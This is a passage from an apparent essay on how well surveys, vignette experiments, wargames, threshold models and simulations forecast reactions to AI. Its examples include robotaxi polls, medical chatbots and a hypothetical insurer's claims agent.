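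Workers may also withhold what they know, because an AI agent may learn from what they write down. *Labor as Capital* reports an experiment in which some of 1,039 employed Americans watched a video about how AI systems can learn from workplace data. In the paper's formal model, reluctance to share knowledge is a rational response to the threat of replacement. Letting each worker sell her own data can leave workers worse off in the model, because every sale weakens the others' bargaining position. Collective ownership of the data solves this problem. A worker might therefore agree to sell her notes when asked alone but vote against the same deal at a union meeting.

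The insurer could test this by paying handlers to write guides to spotting suspicious invoices and telling a random half of them, truthfully, that their guides will help to train the agent. If those guides are shorter or vaguer than the rest, the insurer has measured some resistance that a questionnaire would probably miss. But it would also have revealed its plans to half the office, and they would soon tell the other half, which would weaken the comparison.

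### Owners and middle managers

Employers also have to decide whether to buy the agent. *Beliefs about Bots* (Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar, 2025) reports an experiment on German tax advisers, many of whom employ office staff. Participants estimated how much of the core work in four occupations a machine could do. Three randomly chosen groups then saw some of their estimates next to those of a government research institute, which put the figure at 100% for tax clerks and 62% for tax advisers.

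The employers had guessed too low and revised their estimates upwards, more for clerks than for advisers. They also expected higher revenue and profits, and became more likely to plan training and to adopt AI, but they did not change their plans for hiring and dismissals. Brüll and colleagues then linked the answers to Germany's largest collection of job advertisements and found no change in the number of vacancies these employers posted.

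Studies of this kind rarely check plans against actions. The check only partly supports the survey, however, because the study found no effect on either plans or actions. A survey that did not pick up employers' real intentions could have produced the same agreement. A better test would use information that did change hiring plans, then check whether vacancies changed too.

Merritt and colleagues found a different reaction among 2,000 managers in the United States and Britain, who each watched one of three two-minute videos. The video about AI's productivity benefits had no significant average effect, probably because most managers were already optimistic. The video about AI displacing workers reduced managers' intention to adopt or promote AI by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. About two-thirds of those who watched it scored below the average of the comparison group, which watched a neutral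 video. Managers who saw the displacement video also planned for slightly fewer staff, so a preference for human workers doesn't fully explain their reluctance to adopt AI.

News about automation made German employers keener on AI and British and American managers more wary of it. One possible reason is that a tax adviser who owns the firm keeps the profits, while a middle manager has to deal with the team's reaction. Another is that the Germans read about what machines could do, and the managers heard about people losing work. Nobody has shown both messages to both groups, so either explanation could be right. An insurer that surveys only its directors may still misjudge how quickly its claims department will adopt an AI agent, since team leaders can delay it in ways that directors never see. Merritt and colleagues measured only intentions, so it is unknown whether the managers did delay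 anything.

### An official's opinion and an agency's act

Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials’ views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed 524 local policymakers in 2022 and 504 in 2023. Support for regulating AI rose from 56% to 74%. The change is too large to be chance in samples of this size, but the surveys can't show what caused it. Most of the officials expected to make no decisions about AI in the near future. Their answers are useful evidence of the political mood in local government, but much weaker evidence of what any council will do.

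Even an official with the power to decide rarely decides alone. Suppose a regulator has five commissioners, and each has a 60% chance of voting to ban automated refusals (invented numbers). If they vote independently and a majority is enough, the chance of a ban is

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}\,0.6^{k}\,0.4^{5-k}\approx 0.68$$

If the ban needs all five votes, the chance that it passes is $0.6^5$, or about 8%. The same five opinions give very different forecasts under the two voting rules, and a survey that reports only "60% support" doesn't distinguish between them. Real commissioners also don't vote independently, because they argue, defer to the chair and worry about being overturned in court. Researchers need to watch a group make a decision to learn about this process.

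### Teams, turns and an umpire

In a tabletop exercise, teams play the roles of organisations in an unfolding story. Each team has some information and a goal. In each turn the teams choose what to do, and an umpire decides what happens as a result, using written rules, personal judgement or both. The teams then face the new situation. Wargames began as military exercises of this kind, and companies and governments now use them too. The simplest games take an hour or two, while the largest last for days and can take a year to plan.

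Most games have no comparison group, but researchers can add one. For *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) recruited 214 national-security experts from the armed forces, the intelligence agencies, government and universities, and divided them into 48 teams. Each team advised an American president during a crisis near Taiwan, in which many small Chinese vessels confronted an aircraft carrier and its escorts. The president's priorities, in order, were to protect American lives, protect the ships and avoid escalation.

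In the first move, teams recommended a response and set rules for using a new AI weapon. The researchers randomly varied how accurate the weapon was and how well its crew had trained. The second move assumed that the president had used the weapon, whatever the team had advised, and that it had misfired and caused Chinese casualties. The researchers randomly varied whether China sought to escalate or to keep things as they were. China's behaviour affected the teams' choices, but the weapon's accuracy and the crew's training had no detectable effect.

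That does not show that experts ignore accuracy and training, because the study could easily have missed an effect. The members of a team decide together, so the study has 48 independent decisions, not 214. With 24 teams in each group, a simple comparison would be likely to detect only a very large difference, such as 30% of teams choosing an action in one group and 70% in the other. Few researchers can recruit hundreds of national-security experts, and even hundreds make a small experiment when they decide in teams.

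The first move had no influence on the second, so every team faced the same crisis and the researchers could compare them fairly. But this also meant that no team had to deal with the consequences of its own mistakes or face an opponent who had noticed them. The design is therefore closer to a vignette experiment in which groups discuss their answers than to a game.

Lamparth and colleagues also had three OpenAI models, all now long out of date, simulate the teams. GPT-3.5 matched how often the experts chose an action, at least approximately, on 16 of the 21 possible actions, GPT-4 on ten and GPT-4o on nine. The simulated discussions were less convincing. The players showed a "farcical harmony", and describing them all as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. This is a serious fault in a simulated institution, where the outcome may depend on one stubborn person.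 Today's models may argue better, which could be tested by repeating the study.

### Forty-three races to advanced AI

Intelligence Rising is a more traditional game, in which moves have consequences and the umpire has a lot of freedom. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 sessions held between September 2020 and July 2024. The table compares Intelligence Rising with the Taiwan game.

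| | Taiwan crisis game | Intelligence Rising |
|---|---|---|
| Roles | Every team advises the American president | Two teams play governments and two play technology companies |
| Turns | Two, the second independent of the first | A series, each building on the last |
| Who decides what happens | The researchers' script | A facilitator, using rules and judgement |
| What the researchers randomised | Weapon accuracy, crew training and China's behaviour | Nothing |

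In each turn of Intelligence Rising, a team can take only two policy actions, which it describes in its own words, so it has to prioritize. It also divides its research effort between different kinds of AI. Teams commit to their choices before seeing each other's, and can keep some secret. The facilitator then works out the results and tells everyone what has happened in the world.

In the recurring stories, companies stressed safety to governments but often gave it low priority internally. Teams stole one another's AI secrets, and governments usually reacted late. Several teams often reached the most advanced AI at the same time, and a side losing the race sometimes used force to stop the other from deploying it. Good outcomes almost always required cooperation, but this was hard to achieve, and teams could easily cheat.

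Players could be expected to race in a game about a race to advanced AI, so the 43 games are weak evidence of how governments and companies would behave. The three facilitators also helped design the game, decided the results of players' actions and later wrote the paper. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that this pushed the stories in particular directions. They completed a written record for only 17 games, and otherwise relied mostly on memory and some reports for clients.

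The players were also an unusual group. Most games had at least a few people who worked in AI development or governance, or were training to, which makes the moves better informed. But many players came by word of mouth from circles already worried about AI risk, and five games took place at effective altruism conferences. Two of the groups were from insurance companies.

None of the players risked losing an election or going bankrupt if they chose badly. Players may also find it difficult to think like the people they are playing. The facilitators noticed that even American citizens struggled to switch from playing a president of one party to playing a president of the other. Similarly, a claims manager playing the handlers' union may mostly show what claims managers think of unions, rather than how a union would act.

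### Finding options

People who run games can reply that they are not trying to estimate probabilities. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe innovation games, a type of policy game meant to find options outside the status quo. Such a game succeeds if it produces one good idea, even if its players were atypical and its umpire was biased. Intelligence Rising is mainly a teaching tool, though its designers also consider it useful for exploring what could plausibly happen.

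I think this is a good defence of games, but it doesn't justify everything people conclude from them. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that running the game greatly increased their own concern about the consequences of an AI race, including war. A game can reasonably raise someone's concern by revealing a route to war they had not thought of. How often war breaks out in the game is a much weaker reason for concern, especially for the person who decided whether war broke out.

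The insurer might need only an afternoon to run a role-playing game. Its staff could play the board, while outsiders, preferably with experience in such organizations, play the regulator, a rival insurer and the handlers' union. The rival might start advertising that a human reads every claim, and the union might offer to accept the agent if handlers can overrule its refusals. The game wouldn't show how likely either move is, but the insurer could then test the union's offer in a conjoint experiment or ask forecasters about the rival's move.

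An experiment could test whether games find overlooked options. Before the game, the players would list the responses they expect from each organisation. A second group would do the same, then spend the afternoon in an ordinary meeting instead of playing. If the players add no more useful ideas to their lists than the second group does, the insurer could hold a meeting instead of designing a game.

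## When the technology arrived, had the studies been right?

The insurer can't check any of its studies until the claims agent exists. But researchers once had to ask people to imagine driverless taxis and medical advice from a machine, and large numbers of people now use both. Comparing the old answers with what people do now is fair only if both studies cover the same kind of people, the same product and the same act. Hardly any pair of studies meets all three conditions.

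### Driverless taxis

In 2017, when almost nobody had been in a driverless car, 56% of Americans told Pew Research Center they would not want to ride in one (*Americans’ attitudes toward driverless vehicles*). By 2021 that share had risen to 63%, according to Pew figures quoted by AutoInformed. Waymo now runs driverless taxis in 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). California's regulator counted 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides in the state in September 2026 (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

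Few people took those rides, so they don't refute the surveys. Bishop (2026), in *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car*, reports that 71% of Americans would still be uncomfortable in one. The small number of riders doesn't confirm the surveys either, since most Americans live where no robotaxi operates. Los Angeles County is a fairer test because it has had a public service since November 2024. In the past year, 5% of residents there had used a robotaxi and 28% had used a service with a driver, such as Uber, according to USC Schaeffer's *Rise of the Machines*.

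The 44% who were willing to ride in 2017 would have been a poor forecast of early use. But Pew had asked only whether people would ride given the chance, and someone who wanted to try it once could truthfully say yes. The most common reason willing people gave (37%) was that they loved technology or wanted a new experience.

Even the number of people who have ridden in a driverless car is hard to measure. Gallup found in October 2025 that 10% of Americans had done so, yet Pew found 5% four months later, when the share who had ever ridden in one should not have fallen. Some people may be counting cars that only assist the driver. In 2017, for example, a man explaining to Pew why he was reluctant to ride in a driverless car described a test drive in a Tesla during which he had let go of the wheel.

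The cleanest comparisons repeat a question word for word. James's *More Americans See Driverless Car Future; Few Show Interest* compares Gallup polls from 2018 and 2025. The table also includes results from YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2025) and *Driverless Cars* (2026), and from GrowSF's *Autonomous Vehicle Support* (2025), a poll of San Francisco voters for a local advocacy group.

| Question | Earlier answer | Later answer |
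|---|---|---|
| Would own or lease a driverless car (Americans, Gallup) | 19% in 2018 | 19% in 2025 |
| Roads would be safest with only driverless cars (Americans, Gallup) | 18% in 2018 | 13% in 2025 |
| Expect driverless cars to be common within five years (Americans, Gallup) | 19% in 2018 | 31% in 2025 |
| Enthusiastic about driverless cars (Americans, YouGov) | 25% in September 2025 | 32% in May 2026 |
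| Support allowing robotaxis in the city (San Francisco voters, GrowSF) | 44% in 2023 | 67% in 2025 |

Across the country, people were no keener to own a driverless car after seven years of progress. The AAA Foundation's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) found that comfort with robotaxis fell over that period among drivers who knew something about automation. The YouGov figures may mark the start of a recovery.

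San Francisco changed much more. GrowSF plainly welcomes the result, but its pollsters used the same question both times.

The early surveys were therefore a good guide to what people without robotaxis would keep saying, but a poor guide to opinion in a city that had lived with them for a few years. An insurer should likewise expect a survey taken now to match customers' first reactions to the agent better than their later ones. Those later reactions may not be warmer, though, because every refused claim disappoints someone, whereas most robotaxi rides take passengers where they want to go.

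### Does riding change people's minds?

*America meets the self-driving car* (Batur and Pendyala) reports that, in a survey of 8,567 American adults, 72% of those who had ridden in a driverless car would be comfortable riding in one alone, compared with 21% of everyone else. This difference alone doesn't show that riding made people more comfortable.

But the same figures could appear if riding changed nobody's mind. Imagine 100 people, 25 of whom are comfortable with driverless cars. Five of the comfortable people take a ride, and so do two of the others. Now five of the seven riders (71%) are comfortable, against 20 of the 93 non-riders (22%), although everyone feels as they did before. Riders did differ from non-riders in Batur and Pendyala's survey, where 18.1% of people with graduate degrees had ridden, compared with 3.1% of those with some college or an associate degree.

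Some evidence suggests that exposure matters too. In 2024 the consumer research firm J.D. Power found that among people who had never ridden in a robotaxi, confidence in the technology was 34% in cities that had them and 20% elsewhere. Selection of riders can't explain this gap, but cities that get robotaxis early may have had more trusting residents to begin with. *From Trial to Deployment* (2025) describes a small survey in Wuhan, where robotaxis have been widespread since early 2024. Of the respondents, 60% had used one and about 66% agreed that they were safe, but nobody had surveyed the same people before the cars arrived.

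The San Francisco polls are the best evidence here, because a change in who chose to ride can't by itself raise support among all voters. But they don't show what changed voters' minds. It could have been their own rides, reports of a good safety record, or seeing the cars every day.

The desire for human control seems to persist even after people have ridden in self-driving cars. In 2017, 87% of Americans wanted a law requiring a person in the driver's seat who could take over. Batur and Pendyala found that three in four still want to be able to take control if something goes wrong, and that past riders want this as much as anyone. Those riders got into the cars anyway, and robotaxis now carry passengers with the driver's seat empty. Public support for a rule poorly predicted what regulators would require and what customers would accept.

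### The crashes people were asked about

The vignette experiments on crash dilemmas suggested that people would avoid buying a car that would sacrifice its passengers. When Rahwan and colleagues looked back in 2025, nobody could yet buy a fully driverless car, so there were no sales to compare with the prediction. Taking a robotaxi is a different decision from buying a car, because the passenger commits to it for only 20 minutes or so.

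Crash dilemmas did become an issue for specialists. Rahwan and colleagues say that their studies contributed to a debate among civil society groups and informed policy recommendations, some of which led to legislation. This is good evidence that the studies were influential, but it doesn't show that the researchers foresaw the debate, because they helped to start it.

There is less sign that the dilemmas trouble the wider public. According to Axios' *What San Francisco readers really think about Waymo* (2026), resistance in the city comes from worries about how the cars drive, data privacy and jobs. FOX 4's *Poll* (2026) describes a campaign group's poll in which at least 80% of respondents in three Texas cities wanted companies to report every collision. In 2017, a 64-year-old woman asked Pew whether a car would swerve into traffic to spare an old man on a crossing, but most of the reluctant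 people who gave reasons talked more generally about trust, control and safety. This evidence is indirect, because pollsters rarely ask about dilemmas and people tend to answer the questions they are asked.

The earlier surveys also seem to have missed one attraction of the real product. In Los Angeles County, 21% of women consider robotaxis safe from harassment or crime, compared with 13% for services with a driver. Among men the figures are 25% and 23%. Pew's 2017 list of reasons for wanting to ride did not include avoiding harassment. Pew had asked about "a driverless vehicle", which many people may have pictured as their own car, where there is no strange driver to fear. A vignette about a taxi ride home at midnight might have revealed this advantage years earlier.

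### Medical advice from a machine

The term "algorithm aversion" comes from Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015). In their experiments, people staked a cash bonus on either a statistical model's forecasts or a person's, such as forecasts of how well business students would do. Those who had seen the model's forecasts, including some bad ones, were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it do better than the person.

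Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge similarly found in *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that people were less willing to use medical care from a machine than from a human, and would pay less for it. A major reason was that they expected a machine to overlook what was unusual about them.

These findings would have been a badly wrong forecast of demand. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports that by June 2026, 34% of Americans used chatbots for at least one health purpose, and a quarter used them to diagnose symptoms. Of those who used chatbots for health, 95% found the information at least somewhat helpful.

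The experiments may still have been right about what they measured. Longoni and colleagues compared a human and a machine offering much the same service, but at home the choice is often between a free chatbot now and a doctor's appointment next week. In Pew's survey, 28% of Americans said they used chatbots for health information because it was quick, 22% because it was cheap or free, and 18% because they were uncomfortable talking about the subject. These advantages can outweigh a real preference for doctors. Longoni and colleagues also found that the resistance went away when the machine only supported a human's decision. Many Americans use chatbots in roughly this way, to understand lab results or a diagnosis a doctor has already given them.

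Distrust hasn't disappeared, either. In Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), 51% of adults did not use chatbots, and 45% of these non-users gave doubts about accuracy as a major reason. In the same survey, from February, only 20% of adults used chatbots for medical advice. Some of the difference from June's 34% may be growth over four months, but more of it probably comes from the question, because in June people could say yes to any of eight purposes. Someone could make an old prediction look better or worse by choosing between the two figures.

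Dietvorst and colleagues' result is even harder to check. Their participants saw the model's mistakes immediately, whereas someone who gets bad advice from a chatbot may never find out. Support for robotaxis grew among San Francisco's voters even though they had seen the cars make mistakes, such as freezing in front of minor obstacles, but allowing a robotaxi on the road is different from staking one's own money on it. The claims agent would be closer to the original experiment, since a customer who wins an appeal knows what the agent got wrong.

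### Companions and bargaining partners

AI companions, chatbots that act as a friend or partner, provide a weaker test because the main experiments used products that already existed. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas et al., 2024) reported that talking to one reduced people's loneliness about as much as talking to a person did, and more than they had expected.

The public still expects the opposite. In Pew's June 2026 survey, 39% of Americans thought chatbots did more to hurt than to help people who used them for loneliness, and 19% thought they did more to help. Adults under 30 were more pessimistic, with 49% saying chatbots did more to hurt and 23% more to help, although younger adults are also more likely to use chatbots for emotional support. In February, 4% of adults said they used chatbots for companionship and 10% for emotional support or advice.

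These results are compatible because the experiments measured users' own feelings, over a week at most, while Pew asked people to guess the overall effect on others. A companion could cheer someone up every evening and still leave her with fewer friends after two years. To find out whether this happens, researchers would have to give companions to a random half of a group of lonely people and follow both halves for much longer than a week.

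In laboratory games, people cooperated less with a machine than with a human, and felt freer to exploit it. Rahwan and colleagues argue that this work, which seemed speculative at the time, gave researchers a head start now that companies use AI agents to serve customers. The arrival of these agents shows that the topic was well chosen, but not that people exploit them, and Rahwan and colleagues give no figures on how customers treat them.

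The games may not be a good guide, because a player who cheats a bot in a laboratory often has no human victim in mind, while a customer who cheats an insurer's AI agent is taking money from a company. Some people will feel worse about cheating a company, and others will feel better about it. An insurer could test this by randomly assigning small claims to a human handler or to today's software, telling customers which one is handling their claim, and checking a sample from each group for exaggeration.

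### A moving baseline

Opinion about AI in general has shifted over the same period. Pew has asked Americans since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. The table gives the percentage who said yes, from *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026).

| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 37% | 38% | 52% | 52% |
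| Aged 18–29 | 31% | 29% | 42% | 55% |
| Aged 30–49 | 34% | 34% | 48% | 51% |
| Aged 50–64 | 41% | 43% | 59% | 47% |
| Aged 65 and over | 43% | 45% | 61% | 59% |

Nearly all of the overall rise in concern came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, after ChatGPT's release. The total has hardly changed since, because opposite shifts among age groups offset each other. In 2023 people aged 50 to 64 were much more likely to be concerned than those under 30, but by 2026 they were less likely to be. An insurer that planned in 2023 to win over its middle-aged customers first would, by 2026, have needed to start with its younger ones.

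AI use kept spreading during this period. Pew found that 18% of Americans had ever used ChatGPT in July 2023, and 44% said they used it in February 2026, though Pew had changed the question slightly.

A shift in the public mood doesn't automatically ruin an older study. Suppose that people who are concerned about AI are 16 percentage points more likely than others to appeal against the claims agent (an invented number). If the concerned share rises by 15 points, the overall appeal rate rises by

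$$0.15 \times 16 = 2.4 \text{ points}$$

This error is small compared with others the insurer faces. The calculation assumes that newly concerned people behave like those who were concerned all along. It also assumes that nothing else has changed, but by 2026 many customers had used a chatbot and had their own idea of what an AI agent would be like.

### Worried users

People commonly use technology that worries them. In Pew's June 2026 survey, 21% of people who were more concerned than excited about AI used chatbots for health, compared with 60% of those who were more excited. But 52% of adults were in the concerned group and only 9% in the excited group, so concerned health users outnumbered excited ones by about two to one (about 11% of all adults to about 5%).

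One reason is that people decide whether to use AI, for example to ask a chatbot about a rash, by what they will gain themselves, while their concern is often about its effect on everybody. Someone who thinks AI will destroy jobs can't prevent that by giving up her own chatbot. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) fits this explanation. Heavy users were about as likely as people who had not used AI in the past month to expect a negative effect on jobs (57% and 58%) and on privacy (69% and 68%), though they were less likely to expect one on the United States (29% and 54%). They were also about as likely as other people to oppose new data centres near their homes.

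People don't always choose to use AI, either. In February 2026, 60% of Americans said they read the AI summaries that appear automatically above search results. The claims agent would be more like those summaries than like a health chatbot, because the insurer decides whether the customer deals with it.

A study that measures only attitudes will tend to underestimate use when the product is cheap or unavoidable. Measuring only use will miss resentment, as British officials did when they pointed to sales of GM tomato purée. Even if every customer sends claims to an insurer's AI agent, the insurer can't tell from that whether they like it. Those who dislike it may support a ban or leave when a rival offers a human.

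Individual attitudes also change over time. Annenberg surveyed the same 1,241 people in the spring and summer of 2026. Their expectations about AI's effect on the country correlated at only 0.64 across about four months, even though the overall share with negative expectations barely changed. A study that is right about a population can therefore be a poor guide to what individual participants will think a few months later.

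### What lasted, and what nobody checked

Predictions about which groups would accept driverless cars first have held up fairly well. In 2017, men, people under 50, graduates and city residents were more willing to ride than others. In 2026, men were more than twice as likely as women to have ridden, and riding was most common among adults aged 25 to 44 and the highly educated. Part of this agreement reflects where the services operate and what they cost, but the Los Angeles survey found the same pattern for age and education after accounting for other differences between residents. A San Francisco Chronicle poll, described in Mass Transit's *New poll shows what San Francisco residents really think about Waymo cars*, also found men and college-educated people a little more favourable to self-driving cars than others, and people over 65 less open to them. The reversal in concern between age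 groups shows that such predictions can also fail, especially when people are asked about AI in general rather than a particular product.

Findings about the direction of people's reactions, such as which option they preferred, still held when the comparison stayed the same. People may well still prefer a doctor to a machine if both are free and available at once, but that finding did not predict behaviour because the choice people actually faced was different. Estimates of how many people would do something were the least reliable, except among people whose situation had not changed. For example, 19% of Americans said they would own a driverless car in 2018, and 19% said so again in 2025.

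This record is too small and too selective to yield a success rate. Researchers have little reason to revisit a prediction that failed, and they can't follow up on technologies that never arrive. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 50 of 100 early studies were right, and that researchers later revisited 20 of those and five of the ones that were wrong. Readers would see that 80% of the revisited studies had been right, and might trust the next study far too much.

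Rahwan and colleagues say that these studies are hard to search for, and that technology companies have little incentive to publish their own. No one keeps a systematic register of what researchers predicted, for whom and by when.

Often nobody took a measurement before launch either. LAist reports that the director of the Los Angeles survey added questions about robotaxis only after the cars had opened to the public, "largely out of curiosity". London does have a measurement from before launch. In June 2026 GLA's *Autonomous Vehicles Polling* (2026) found that 29% of Londoners supported introducing driverless passenger vehicles in the city and 42% opposed it. The city government could ask the same question again after the cars have been running for two years. If it asked the same 1,053 people, it could see whether those who rode in the cars had changed their minds or had liked the idea from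 the start.

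## Can these methods foresee second-order effects, and how far ahead?

Rahwan and colleagues explain what they want from experiments by quoting a remark passed on by the science fiction writer Frederik Pohl, that a good science fiction story should predict the traffic jam and not just the car. O'Toole (2025), in *Predicting traffic jams, drive-in theaters, and the sexual revolution*, finds an earlier form in a 1953 essay by Isaac Asimov, who thought that in 1880 it would have been easy to predict an automobile but very hard to predict "a traffic problem".

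A second-order effect arises from people's reactions to a technology and to each other, rather than directly from the technology. Traffic jams are an example. A survey of future motorists would probably have missed them, because each person could have honestly estimated a 20-minute drive to town, which would be correct on an empty road, without accounting for the traffic the others would create.

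The insurer's survey has the same weakness. Suppose 40% of people say they would appeal if the claims agent refused their claim. Once the agent is in use, some customers will hear that a neighbour appealed and won. The insurer may raise premiums if appeals cost more than the agent saves, and it may change the agent to offer part of the money instead of refusing outright. A regulator may require a human to review every refusal. The survey can't capture any of this, even with a thousand participants, because each one answers as if hers were the only refused claim.

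### A hundred people in a square

Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, showed that a group's average attitude can be a poor guide to what the group will do. He gave each person a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person joins in. In his example, 100 people are in a square, one with each threshold from 0 to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 then joins, which brings in the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

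If one person's threshold changes from 1 to 2, somebody still breaks a window, but nobody joins in, and the riot ends there. The average threshold has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51. No survey could distinguish the two crowds, though Granovetter expects that newspapers would describe the first as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a troublemaker.

The general rule is short. Let $F(x)$ be the share of people whose threshold is $x$ or lower, and $r(t)$ the share who have joined by step $t$. Then

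$$r(t+1) = F\big(r(t)\big)$$

and the process stops when $F(r) = r$.

Small changes can also have large effects in less artificial crowds. Granovetter considered 100 people whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25, and varied only their spread. As the standard deviation increased to about 12.2, the number of rioters rose gradually to about six, but just beyond that point it jumped to nearly 100. He found no obvious sociological reason for the jump, which comes purely from the arithmetic.

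Chance also matters, so even someone who knew every threshold in a city couldn't predict what the next crowd would do. Suppose thresholds in a large city are spread evenly from 0% to 99%, and crowds of 100 gather at random. About 37% of the crowds will contain nobody with a threshold of 0%, and another 14% will contain exactly one such person but nobody with a threshold of 1%. Just over half of the crowds will therefore produce at most one rioter.

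In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) object that real people don't follow their thresholds as strictly as Granovetter's model assumes, where someone with a threshold of 30 always joins once there are 30 rioters and never before. Macy and Evtushenko let simulated people sometimes act early or hold back, mostly when the number of rioters was close to their threshold. When the bell curve of thresholds had its critical spread, Granovetter's rule led almost everyone to riot in about a quarter of the simulated crowds of 100. With a little randomness, all the crowds rioted within about 25 steps, because somebody usually acted early when a gap in the thresholds would otherwise have stopped the riot from spreading.

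That should reassure an insurer with a million customers, since one missing person is unlikely to determine what they all do. But groups of ten remained hard to predict. Randomness also made some outcomes less predictable, because a riot occasionally started by chance in a crowd with too few instigators. These calculations are all about imaginary people, so they show what can happen in a crowd but not how often it happens.

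### Eight copies of one market

*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) reports an experiment on a website where 14,341 visitors, mostly recruited through a site for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers randomly assigned the others to eight "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. The download counts in each world started at zero, so the researchers could watch the same market develop eight times.

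In every world, the counts made popular songs more popular and unpopular ones less so. A song's success also varied more between worlds than between groups of visitors who chose independently. Both effects grew when the researchers listed the songs in order of downloads. The best songs, judged by the choices of visitors who saw no counts, rarely did badly, and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Salganik and colleagues concluded that no one, however skilled or well informed, can fully predict success in such a market.

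An ordinary survey resembles the group that saw no counts. It can identify a song that will probably not fail, but it can't reliably pick the hit. Running several parallel groups can at least show how unpredictable the outcome is. For example, with invented numbers, the insurer could set up eight online groups of customers and show each group how many of its own members had appealed against the agent. If the appeal rates were between 30% and 35% in all eight, the insurer could plan around that range. If they ranged from 15% to 70%, it would know not to trust a single figure.

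This method needs thousands of participants to produce only eight outcomes. Visitors to the music market also came only once and couldn't discuss the songs, and Salganik and colleagues expect social influence to be much stronger in real markets, which have advertising and critics. Bands couldn't rewrite songs that were doing badly. The experiment tested how people respond to each other, but not how companies or governments then respond to them.

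### Measuring a threshold

A vignette experiment could estimate thresholds more cheaply. The researcher would tell each randomly assigned group that a different share of refused customers had appealed, then ask its members whether they would appeal too. Their answers would give an estimate of Granovetter's $F$. The results might look like this, though all the numbers are invented.

| Share of other customers said to have appealed | Share who would then appeal |
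|---|---|
| 0% | 10% |
| 10% | 14% |
| 20% | 19% |
| 30% | 32% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 70% | 75% |
| 90% | 80% |

If nobody has appealed yet, 10% of customers will. When others hear about them, the figure rises to 14%, then 16%, and settles at 18%. But if a newspaper convinces customers that 30% of them appeal, 32% do, and the rate soon rises to 35% and eventually settles at about 77%. The same customers could therefore settle at either 18% or 77% in response to the same agent.

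The forecast also depends heavily on the row for the 20% group. If the true figure there were 22% instead of 19%, appeals would climb to 77% even without a newspaper's influence. With 500 people in that group, the margin of error would be about 3.4 points, so the survey couldn't rule this out.

People may also respond more strongly to what their friends do than to a reported percentage. In one of Granovetter's examples, a person will riot once half the crowd has, and 48 of the 100 people present are rioting. She has 20 friends there, 15 of whom have joined. If she counts each friend twice, the total is 63 rioters out of 120, or 52.5%, so she joins in. To predict that, a researcher would need to know who talks to whom, and few surveys collect that information.

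### Simulating the whole crowd

An agent-based model is a computer program in which many simulated people follow rules and affect one another. The threshold models are simple examples. A researcher could add an insurer that raises premiums when appeals rise and a regulator that acts after enough complaints, then run the program thousands of times. Rahwan and colleagues consider such models a useful complement to experiments on people, but note that simulations of how driverless cars might affect city land use and commuting are highly sensitive to the modeller's assumptions. A researcher might find that appeals can settle at two different levels, but how likely each is in the model depends on the rules the researcher chose.

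With language models, researchers can avoid writing all the rules by hand. Simulated customers could read each other's posts, complain to a simulated regulator and perhaps try something the researchers hadn't thought of.

A simulated society may get the outcome badly wrong even if its average opinion is right, because simulated people tend to be too alike. Suppose real customers' thresholds for appealing average 25 with a standard deviation of 14 (invented numbers). Granovetter's equation then predicts that nearly all of them will end up appealing. If simulated customers have the same average but only 60% of the variance, as in the Baltimore survey, their standard deviation is 10.8 and the equation predicts that only one or two in 100 will appeal. Nobody measured thresholds in Baltimore, so the size of this error is a guess, but too little variety is a more serious fault in a simulated crowd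 than in a simulated poll.

*What AI Speaks for Your Community* (2025) compared language-model agents' opinions of the data centres that run AI with those in a human poll. The agents and the people gave much the same reasons for opposing data centres, and water use and electricity bills were prominent among the agents' worries. Both ranked tax revenue highly as a benefit, but people next chose jobs while the agents chose better infrastructure, perhaps because the surveys differed. The polls also covered different places, so the comparison is rough.

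Even a perfect match would not show that a simulated society can predict how opinion spreads. To test that, researchers would have to simulate many real towns using only information from before a certain date, record which towns they expect to organise against a project, and wait to see which ones do. American voters have since produced many results that could be used in such a test.

### Writing down what might follow

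Every method so far requires somebody to think of the effect first. Researchers can't ask about traffic jams in a questionnaire or include them in a simulation without some idea that roads might fill up. Scenario writing is one way to find such ideas.

Professional writers have not been very good at foreseeing second-order effects. O'Toole quotes Robert Heinlein, who wrote in 1966 that he knew of no author who had foreseen how the car would change American courtship. O'Toole also quotes the editor Gardner Dozois, who wrote in 1972 that most science fiction could predict the car and some could predict the drive-in cinema, but that stories predicting how the drive-in would change teenagers' sexual behaviour were "vanishingly rare".

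Ordinary people may notice things that professionals miss, because they know their own circumstances. A claims handler, for example, can describe what happens in the office when a big storm coincides with a software failure. A language model can write hundreds of scenarios in an hour, but if they all come from one model, many may tell much the same story. Ashkinaze and colleagues had people write stories with a model's help. They measured how the stories changed the writers' attitudes, but not whether the events in them were likely.

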